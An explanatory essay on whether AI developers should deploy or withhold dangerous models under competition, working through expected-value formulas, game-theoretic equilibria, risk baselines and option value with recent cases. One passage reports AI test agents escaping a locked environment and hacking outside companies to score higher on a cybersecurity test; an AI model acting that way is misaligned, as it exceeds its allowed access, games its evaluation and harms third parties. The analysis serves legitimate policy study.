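# Deploying or withholding dangerous AI under competition: how to reason about what would happen otherwise

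## The decision and its unrealised alternatives

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It made this decision largely because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, a small number of partners received access for defensive cybersecurity work only.

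A developer or government that holds a powerful and possibly dangerous AI system must choose whether to release it or withhold it, which can mean delaying release, restricting it or refusing it outright. To choose well, it must compare what would happen in each case, and much of that depends on competitors. If all of Anthropic's rivals had been years behind, withholding Mythos Preview from the public might have kept its abilities from attackers for years. With rivals close behind, the same decision may do so for only a few months, until another company, possibly a less careful one, releases a similar model. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, says that more time to deal with the technology would probably be good, but that a slowdown that simply lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. It adds that a pause by one company alone would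 change who is in front without bringing about any wider deliberation.

Governments sometimes decide whether a system can be deployed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Fortune, 2026). A government in that position faces the same comparison, with foreign developers among the rivals.

### Degrees of release

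Developers usually have options between withholding a system and releasing it fully. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a deployment decision as settling whether a system becomes available, how, and under what conditions. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sets out six levels of release. The first is a fully closed system, which outsiders may not even know exists. The others, in order of increasing openness, are staged release, access through a website hosted by the developer, access through an API (an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the model), downloadable models, and fully open systems, training data included. The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can study and audit it, and the harder it is for the developer to control what people do with it. In Solaiman's view, however, closure concentrates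 power in the few organisations able to build such systems.

The biggest difference on this scale is between offering a model through an API and letting people download it. While the model runs on servers that the developer controls, the developer can monitor how people use it, enforce rules and cut off access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this arrangement "structured access" and credits it to Shevlane. Once other people have copies of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall them, whereas a developer that withholds a model can usually release it later.

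Internal use is the most restrictive option that developers commonly take, but it is still a kind of deployment. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review meant to provide some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and they give reasons not to regard it as safe. Companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may give them permissions no customer would get, such as the ability to launch training runs. A company that uses its best model for AI research also affects how soon the next model arrives. A developer can therefore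 withhold a model from every customer and still continue developing at full speed.

Outsiders see little of how developers use their models internally. California requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use their models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither California's requirement nor the code specifies what information about internal deployment developers should disclose.

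The next most open option is release to selected partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners for Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's aim was to give defenders a head start. In a staged release, the developer gives more people access, or releases larger models, on a timetable. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, each larger than the last, and studied possible harms between releases.

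A developer that withholds one model may only be delaying the release of its abilities. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted Anthropic's announcement that it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped eventually to offer models of its class widely, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. Two months later, it released one such model at two points on the scale on the same day. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced on 9 June that Claude Fable 5 was open to all customers with safeguards, while Mythos 5, the same model without those safety filters, went to a small group that already had access to Mythos Preview. If a customer asked Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, a different, older model answered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without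 Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

A pause in development is a different kind of restraint from withholding a finished system, because it stops work on the next one. A developer can do either or both. OpenAI did both in the summer of 2026, when it delayed its model Astra and, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), stopped part of its training for two weeks.

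### Before the choice and after it

Before acting, the decider asks what will happen under each option. Afterwards, people ask what would have happened under the option the decider rejected. Both questions involve a counterfactual, meaning the outcome of a different choice.

In its system card, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from novel chemical and biological weapons would remain low, "with substantial uncertainty", even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. It did not release the model that widely, so events will never directly confirm or refute the judgement.

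An accident at OpenAI raised the backward-looking question of what would have happened under different safeguards. In July 2026, the company disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later reported that, based on retrospective testing, the company believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This claim is about as testable as a claim about an unrealised past can be, because engineers can rerun software with a setting changed but cannot rerun the behaviour of a competitor, a market or a government.

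Before deciding whether to deploy or withhold a model, a developer can observe neither outcome, and afterwards it can observe only the outcome of the choice it made. Doctors likewise cannot see how the same patient would fare both with and without a drug, but they can compare thousands of patients who took it with thousands who did not. There have been only a few releases of the most powerful models, no two of them alike, and the developers watch one another, so a company that held back is a poor control for one that went ahead.

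Even the actual outcome is weak evidence about whether the choice was right. A release with a one-in-ten chance of causing disaster will usually turn out to be harmless, and the decision will look wise. Withholding a model can look unnecessary even when it averts a disaster, because there would also have been no disaster if the model had been harmless. The other evidence is indirect and comes from formal models, experiments and the conduct of rivals in comparable cases.

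### Developer A, developer B and some terms

A fixed example makes the comparison easier to analyse. Developer A has a finished model, and rival B is about six months behind. A can release its model now or withhold it.

A can compare its options by calculating the expected value of each. It multiplies the value of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then adds the results. If release had a 90 percent chance of doing good worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of doing harm worth 50, its expected value would be 9 minus 5, or 4.

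Absolute risk is the total chance of serious harm, whoever causes it. Marginal risk is how much a system raises that chance compared with a stated baseline, the world without that system. If the chance of a major cyberattack this year is 5 percent without A's model and 7 percent with it, the absolute risk after release is 7 percent and the marginal risk is 2 percentage points. The marginal risk depends on the baseline, because a world without A's model may still contain B's.

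Because A is partly choosing how long a danger lasts and when it begins, it also needs a measure of risk over time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing AI companies, gives a simple case: a hazard of 1 percent a month, kept up for a year, comes to a probability of about 11 percent. (The monthly hazards add up to 0.12, and 1 − e^(−0.12) is roughly 0.11. The result falls short of 12 percent because each month's danger counts only if the earlier months passed safely.)

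Gan divides the hazard into state hazard, which comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. In Gan's model, pausing development ends step hazard at once, while state hazard continues and shrinks only as safety research accumulates. Withholding a release differs from a pause because if A keeps its finished model from the public but continues training its successor, it does not reduce step hazard.

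Two more terms come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Suppose A and B value the possible outcomes as follows, with A's value first in each pair.

| | B releases | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A holds back | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player best whatever the other does. Here the dominant strategy is to release. A gets 2 instead of 1 if B releases, and 4 instead of 3 if B holds back. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither player would gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium here is for both to release, even though each would prefer that both hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios used that name for the AI companies' position in July 2026, when more than 1,200 of their employees signed a petition acknowledging that no single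 company could afford to slow down by itself.

Whether the companies are in that position depends on the payoffs. If A's payoff for releasing while B holds back falls from 4 to 2.5, because rushing ahead endangers A too, and B's payoff changes in the same way, release is no longer dominant. Each company still does better to release if its rival releases, but now does better to hold back if its rival holds back. The game then has two equilibria, one in which both release and one in which both hold back.

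Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found something similar in a more elaborate model. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by holding development back so that safety research keeps up. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Assuming a prisoner's dilemma from the start would therefore be a mistake.

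### What B might do

A's calculation needs a list of the things that B could do:

1. B proceeds anyway.
2. B slows down too.
3. B runs out of money, or its project fails.
4. B copies A's system.
5. B causes the disaster itself.

Each of these can happen whether A releases or holds back, which makes ten cases, and the probabilities may differ depending on A's choice. The cases can also overlap, since B might copy A's model and then proceed faster than before.

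If B proceeds on its original schedule, A's restraint delays the capability by only about six months. That delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair software. B may instead slow down somewhat in response. In Gan's calculations, when one company adopts the slower pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals also slow down, but not all the way to that pace.

A would most like to bring about a full slowdown by B, but such a slowdown is hard to confirm. Anthropic wrote in its June essay that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and added that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Fudenberg and Koh find that if a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment, that firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

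If B failed, the six-month delay would become much longer, at least until a third developer caught up. B's failure might have nothing to do with A. The same essay mentions a sudden drop in the supply of computing power or electricity, which would slow progress and make further investment more expensive for every developer.

Copying, by contrast, shortens B's six months. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. In August 2026, Willison noted a call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation requires access to A's outputs, so a wide release makes it easier. Theft is possible even without a release, and a cautious release may not keep the weights private. Solaiman recorded that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered the model in hosted form.

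Finally, B may cause the disaster that A was trying to avoid. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all of them stand to gain, so A bears the risk of B's carelessness whatever A does with its own AI. B could cause a disaster even before releasing anything. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test, and a similar accident could happen at B well before its six months are up.

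## Calculating the expected value of releasing and of holding back

Take developer A again, with its finished model and a rival, B, about six months behind. Before weighing any benefits, A can estimate how likely a catastrophe is if it deploys the model and how likely one is if it withholds it. It needs four probabilities, all covering the same period of, say, two years:

- hA, the chance that A's model causes a catastrophe if A releases it
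- hB, the chance that B's model causes one if B releases it
- qD, the chance that B releases if A deploys
- qW, the chance that B releases if A withholds

If A withholds, a catastrophe can come only from B, which would have to release its model and then have it go wrong. The chance of that is qW × hB. If A deploys, the world must get through two dangers. It gets through A's with probability 1 − hA and through B's with probability 1 − qD × hB. If the risks are independent, meaning that a failure of one model makes a failure of the other neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting through both is the product of the two:

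Risk if A deploys = 1 − (1 − hA)(1 − qD × hB)

Risk if A withholds = qW × hB

Similar models may share the same dangers, in which case the true risk after A deploys is somewhat lower than the formula gives.

### Three cases

Suppose hA is 2 percent and hB is 6 percent, so A's model is safer. The result then depends on how B responds.

| B's response | qD | qW | Risk if A deploys | Risk if A withholds |
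|---|---|---|---|---|
| B releases whatever A does | 1 | 1 | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| A's release spurs B on | 0.9 | 0.7 | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| A's release displaces B's | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.4% | 5.4% |

In this calculation, a rival's certain release is hardly a reason for A to go ahead, though people often treat it as a good one. Withholding lowers the risk by 2 percentage points if B does not exist and by 1.9 points if B is certain to release. The difference comes from the cases in which B's model would have caused a catastrophe anyway. B's release does reduce the share of the total risk that A can remove by withholding, from all of it to about a quarter.

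Withholding gains more, 3.1 points, if A's release would make B more likely to release. Deploying is better only in the third case, where A's release makes B much less likely to release, perhaps because A has taken the customers or investors B was counting on.

### Break-even displacement

Displacement is the amount by which A's release lowers the chance that B releases, or qW − qD. In the third case it is 0.5. To find how much displacement A needs, multiply out the formula for deploying, which gives hA + qD × hB − hA × qD × hB. Deploying is safer when this is less than qW × hB. Collecting the terms and dividing by hB gives the condition:

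qW − qD > (hA/hB)(1 − qD × hB)

With the numbers above, hA/hB is one third and the bracketed term is always between 0.94 and 1, so the break-even displacement is about one third. If B would release with 90 percent probability when A withholds, A's release has to lower that probability to below about 58 percent.

Because qW cannot be more than 1, the amount of displacement needed to make deploying safer may be impossible. In this example, deploying could not be the safer choice if B would still release with a probability of 68 percent or more after A deployed. Deploying also could not be safer if A's model were at least as dangerous as B's, however much displacement there was, so the displacement argument works only for a developer that is more careful than its rival.

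So far hB has stayed the same whatever A does, but A's release could lower it. Defenders might use A's model to repair software that B's model would otherwise help people attack, or B might adopt A's safety methods. Write hB′ for the danger of B's model after A's release. Deploying is then safer if

hB′ < (qW × hB − hA) / (qD × (1 − hA))

When B is certain to release either way, hB′ must fall from 6 percent to below 4.1 percent. In the second case, where A's release makes B more likely to release, it must fall below 2.5 percent. If B instead skipped tests to catch up and hB′ rose to 8 percent, the total risk in the first case would be 9.8 percent if A deployed, against 6.0 percent if it withheld.

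### The deployment problem

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy, described the "AI deployment problem" of deciding how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to deploying their own. He compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers. He imagined a company, Magma, that could within a year develop AI able to automate most scientific and technological research, and that had between six months and two years before anyone else was likely to deploy something similar. Magma faces "action risk", the danger that its own system causes a catastrophe, and "inaction risk", the danger that a less careful developer's system does. Action risk corresponds roughly to hA, and inaction risk to qW × hB.

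He thought Magma should use its lead to make its system safer, protect it from theft and seek agreements with other companies, even mergers, rather than simply choose between the two risks. It should also give competitors evidence about the dangers and methods for reducing them. In the terms used here, Magma would be trying to lower hA, hB and qW before it had to decide. Once it was confident that its system was safe, it should deploy quickly, for example to find and patch security holes before someone else's unsafe system could exploit them.

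Karnofsky's scenario is favourable because Magma means well and can work with a monitoring organisation that tracks dangerous projects and may have the power to stop them. He also acknowledged that a developer can easily talk itself into believing that its own system is safer than everyone else's, a belief that the case for displacement requires.

### Adding the benefits

A model that causes no catastrophe may do a great deal of good. Let b be the additional benefit of deploying rather than withholding, and L the loss from a catastrophe, measured in the same units. Roughly, deploying has the higher expected value if

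b > (risk if A deploys − risk if A withholds) × L

In the first case, deploying raises the risk of catastrophe by 1.9 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be less than about 53 times as bad as the release is good. In the second case, the limit is about 32 times. In the third, deploying reduces the risk, and any benefits strengthen the case for it.

The benefits of A's release also depend on what B does. If B will offer a similar model in six months, A's release mainly gives users such a model six months earlier. If A discounts the harms of its release because B would cause them anyway, it must discount the benefits for the same reason.

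Defensive uses are an important benefit of a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, report that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before any public release. Their game-theoretic model suggests that general access would have helped defenders less, because attackers have fewer steps to complete. An attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, distribute it and wait for people to install it. Giving defenders access first can offset this disadvantage, but the developer has to weigh the added protection against the drawbacks of delaying general release. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because Landolt and colleagues used a panel of language models to estimate how capable each side would be.

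The gap also lasts only while attackers lack an equivalent model, and B may supply one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders put a model to use before attackers obtain a substitute and before public release:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute (by theft, copying or a competitor's release), and τ is the length of the defenders' exclusive access. With Commey's illustrative rates of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 a year, six months of exclusive access would succeed about 60 percent of the time. If defenders were slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers fast (λ = 4), even a full year would succeed only 11 percent of the time, and a longer period would add almost nothing.

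Revenue is another benefit, if A spends it on safety research that would not otherwise happen. Some of that revenue would have gone to B, which might have spent it less carefully or might also have spent it on safety. Competition can also offset part of the research's benefit. In one of Gan's calculations, more productive safety research would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept their original speed, but they respond by developing faster, so it falls only to 66 percent.

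Delay does harm even when nobody would profit from the release. If a system could cure diseases, people would die while waiting for it. How much weight this harm deserves depends on what the system can do and how soon someone else would provide the same thing.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

Economists and philosophers have mostly studied this trade-off for much larger stakes than a single release. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, if AI might either greatly raise living standards or end humanity. A 2023 working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets out the full calculation.

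Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a fixed yearly risk of extinction. Another year of AI is worthwhile if the risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life relative to average yearly consumption, does not exceed the growth rate. Common estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. A 1 percent risk is then equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should go ahead. At a 2 percent risk the loss is 12 percent, and society should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but they show that a difference no expert could reliably measure can reverse the answer.

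With the 1 percent risk, how long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If it loses value slowly, as under the common assumption of logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the chance of extinction would be about one in three. If it loses value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

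Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction that society should accept in return for 10 percent growth. With a coefficient of 2, it is 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1 percent, because this coefficient implies a limit to how much good consumption can do. The acceptable risk would rise much more, to 29 percent, if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100.

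A developer cannot apply these limits to its own release, because Jones compares having the AI with not having it, while A often compares its release now with B's release in six months. By the same rule, six months of growth at 10 percent, worth about 5 percent of consumption, would justify an extra extinction risk of only about 0.8 percent. A's release adds 1.9 points in the first case, so A should withhold if the catastrophe were extinction.

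The result also depends on how much weight the calculation gives to future people. When Jones gives the far future almost as much weight as the present, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can exceed 90 percent if AI also makes future generations live longer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead calculates how much consumption a planner would give up to remove a risk of extinction, and finds that it can be a substantial share even when the risk is almost negligible.

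Jones does not model safety research, but notes that waiting until the risk has fallen might be best. Houlden's extension of Jones's work, *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), added the option of a pause. An August 2025 correction reported that the original code had missed some of the best solutions, and that pausing was optimal in some cases after all.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) mainly considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and counts only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a risk x of killing everyone is acceptable when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which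 means x must be below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit is 33 percent.

The comparison changes when it is possible to launch later. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk of a launch, but about 170,000 people die every day. An earlier model by Binder (2021), as Bostrom summarises it, weighs the risk of a launch against the background risk to humanity's survival without superintelligence, and finds that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals that background risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for different rates of safety progress. If the initial risk is 20 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If research halves the risk each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If the risk does not fall at all, it is best to launch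 at once.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best strategy is therefore to develop superintelligence quickly and pause briefly before deploying it. In one of them, the best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 percent and 1.3 years for a risk of 20 percent. If A faced the same choice, only the shorter pause would fit within its six-month lead.

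The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that adding up years of life leaves out much of what people want, such as for their children to live happily or for the world not to end. The reply acknowledged these preferences and defended the calculation as one part of a larger view. Bostrom left future generations for later work, and including them could change the answer completely, since extinction would prevent them from existing.

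Bostrom's calculation also assumes that a single decision-maker chooses the date. He recognises that nobody has this control, and lists ways a real pause could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous organisations or secret programmes, or better chips and algorithms might accumulate during the pause and cause a dangerous jump in capabilities when it ended. He does not quantify any of these risks.

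Competing developers may not want what is best for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Giving such actors better safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk of extinction.

### Waiting, testing and keeping options open

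The calculation so far leaves out one reason to wait, which is that withholding a model keeps the choice open and publishing its weights is irreversible. *Metis AI* (2026) traces the idea to the economists Arrow and Fisher, who in 1974 used the term "quasi-option value" for the benefit of being able to act differently when new information arrives. Dixit and Pindyck later compared making an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option. Acting uses up the option, so the expected gain must at least match the option's value.

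The option has value only if A will learn something useful and can act on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which concerns companies adopting AI, repeats a warning from Adner and Levinthal that many sequential decisions are not real options. A real option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible losses and a meaningful decision still to come. A's commercial lead does not meet these conditions if B's release will soon end it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* also describes a middle course in which a company runs a limited trial that costs something but produces knowledge that waiting alone would not. An AI developer can run such a trial by giving selected partners access.

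An example shows how a lead changes the value of information. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its model carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe and a 20 percent chance that it carries an 8 percent risk, which still averages 2 percent. Suppose also that a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and that each month A's model is available before B's brings 0.5 units of benefit. B will release in six months whatever A does, so the risk from B's model is almost the same under every option and can be left out.

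If A releases now, it expects a benefit of 3 and a loss of 2, for a net gain of 1. If it first spends a month on a perfect test and releases only if the model passes, its expected gain is 0.8 × (2.5 − 0.5), or 1.6, so the test is worth the delay. A three-month test reduces the gain to 0.8, which is worse than releasing without a test. A test that takes more than two and a half months isn't worth running.

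The test must also be reliable. If a one-month test misses half of the dangerous models, the expected gain falls from 1.6 to 1.05, hardly better than no test. And if A would release the model whatever the result, the test only delays the release by a month.

Safety tests can shorten the wait before launch as well as lengthen it. Bostrom added imperfect tests to eight scenarios, and they raised expected value in all of them. In one, they lengthened the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, they shortened the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, although the average risk rose from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Developers can launch early if the results are good, and hold off on a launch they would otherwise have made if the results are bad.

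Test results can also change which developer should go first. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* gives an example in which firm 1 has a 10 percent chance of building a safe system and firm 2 has a 4 percent chance. Firm 1 looks like the better choice before testing, but after testing its system, it will put its own chance below 4 percent more than half the time, and will then prefer to let firm 2 try. If the test is conclusive, this happens 90 percent of the time. An agreement to deploy whichever system turns out to be safest could therefore be valuable to both firms. But a developer would have to give up a finished system because of its own test results and trust the other firm to test as honestly.

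The best point in development to stop and learn is less clear. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that an early pause protects more of the development that follows. But later research may be more productive, because stronger models can help with it, and its findings have less time to become outdated. If productivity stays constant and knowledge never becomes outdated, learning first is best. Bostrom's case for pausing after the system exists assumes that research becomes more productive later. A pause at either point must produce knowledge to be useful. When Gan removes safety learning from his calculation, slower development only prolongs exposure to models already in use and makes a catastrophe more likely.

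### When the probabilities are guesses

Nobody has measured hA or hB for a frontier model, and qD and qW are guesses about another company's conduct. One response is to use ranges instead, such as 1 to 4 percent for hA and 3 to 12 percent for hB. If B is certain to release either way, withholding reduces the risk by between 0.9 and 3.9 percentage points across these ranges, so A can conclude that withholding is safer without knowing the exact figures. The case for releasing to displace B depends much more on those figures, because the break-even displacement could be as little as 0.08 or more than 1, which no release could achieve.

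The objection to ranges is that an analyst has to choose them, and that choice can change the result considerably. Commey compared four release policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted open weights, under 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrow ranges, 18.3 percent with standard ranges and 32.3 percent with wide ones. Commey stresses that these figures are not probabilities that controlled access is right.

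A break-even test requires A to judge only whether its own release would lower the chance of B's release by more than a third, which is easier than estimating B's behaviour exactly. The answer will often be obvious. For example, a well-funded rival with a nearly finished model is unlikely to abandon it because A released first. However, the one-third threshold depends on two other guesses, and someone who wants to release can lower it by assuming that B is more reckless. Some comparisons also have no break-even point. In Commey's model, open release can become better than controlled access once attackers obtain substitutes quickly enough, but if misuse or irreversible losses are severe, controlled access stays better no matter how quickly they get them.

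Worst-case rules don't use probabilities. *Metis AI* cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 for giving disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when consequences are irreversible. A strict version says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under competition this gives no answer, because deploying could lead to a catastrophe, and so could withholding if B might release. A could instead compare each option's highest risk across the three cases, which is 7.9 percent for deploying and 6.0 percent for withholding. This comparison favours withholding, but it doesn't account for how likely each case is.

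Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option that could turn out worse than the alternative by the smallest amount. Across the three cases, deploying adds at most 3.1 percentage points of risk compared with withholding, and withholding adds at most 1.0 point compared with deploying, so the rule favours withholding. Suppose there is also a fourth case, in which B is certain to release if A withholds and certain not to if A deploys. The risk is then 2 percent if A deploys and 6 percent if it withholds. Because withholding could now add 4 points, the rule favours deploying. Adding one extreme case can reverse the recommendation even if that case is very improbable, because the rule ignores probabilities.

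## Choosing the baseline: what a model adds to existing risk

The sums above require A to estimate how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe, which developers rarely attempt. They usually estimate marginal risk instead, and the result depends on what they count as already existing. Suppose that B released first, and that the yearly chance of a major cyberattack was 2 percent with the technology of 2023, 5 percent once A's previous model was in use, and 6.5 percent after B's release. A's new model would raise it to 7 percent. The model then adds 5 points compared with 2023, 2 points compared with A's previous model, and half a point compared with the world that includes B's. All three figures are correct, but a company willing to add at most one point of risk would release the model only if it used the last one.

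### Reasons to measure a difference

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence from which to estimate their total probability. A comparison can be informative even when both totals are unknown. For example, an evaluator can give some novices an AI model and others only a search engine, and see which group gets further in planning a laboratory procedure, without knowing how many terrorists would try the same thing. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. The true outcomes may be costly to collect or never become known, but the organisation can still compare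 the two systems.

The other reason is that safeguards also hinder legitimate work. A model that refuses questions about a virus will refuse them from students and vaccine researchers too. If anyone can get the same answers from a textbook or another company's free model, the refusals inconvenience these people without making anyone safer.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk mainly for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. For a danger that AI creates, such as a system escaping human control, the baseline without AI is zero, so marginal and absolute risk are the same for the first system that poses the danger. The paper also advises stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

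The idea became prominent in AI policy through the dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for assessing a possible misuse:

1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
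4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps. They concluded that a study that left steps out did not show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though its analysis might still be sound. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a clear increase in risk, and there were already victims. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models could be adapted to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use them easily. For automated searches for software flaws, they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

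That second finding predates Claude Mythos Preview by two years. It may have been right at the time, but an assessment of marginal risk goes out of date when models or the alternatives to them improve.

### Before AI or after it

Williams and colleagues list four kinds of baseline, one of which is human performance on a task. This baseline is useful for judging capability, but it gives a test score rather than a probability of harm, and the score depends on which humans took the test. A model may outperform undergraduates at planning an experiment and still have nothing to teach a virologist. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines need more rigour and transparency before such comparisons mean much.

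The second baseline is the state of the world at an earlier date, such as 2023. The third is the developer's previous model. This comparison is the easiest to make well, since the developer has full access to both models, but it is the least informative about total risk, because the previous model may already have been dangerous. The fourth is a competitor's model.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) sort baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the cyberattack example, A's model adds 5 points to a pre-AI baseline and half a point to a post-AI baseline. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies were inconsistent in specifying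 which type they used. They warn that a move towards post-AI baselines could make every new model look safe enough while the models' combined risk became unacceptable. They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) shows how much the policies differed in June of that year. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before taking safeguards into account. Meta asked whether a model made "net new" outcomes possible, meaning outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. Microsoft compared its models with current tools and information,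 including open-weight models. If a new model helped novices only as much as an already available open model did, Anthropic could find a large increase in its initial assessment while Meta found none.

The Forum gives three arguments against a baseline that never changes. It could handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and without industry-wide standards developers might be unable to keep to it. It also ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. If criminals have become better organised since 2023, comparing today with 2023 overstates the risk the new model adds. A developer could avoid this by comparing today's world with the same world without AI, but nobody can observe that world, and it becomes harder to imagine every year.

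The other two arguments are about competition and don't show that the measurement is wrong. A can report that its model would leave the risk 5 points above the 2023 level and only half a point above the current one, so that readers at least see both figures, and then argue for release from the second. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) still lists as unsolved how to measure risk in a way that is comparable across companies and reflects how risk accumulates.

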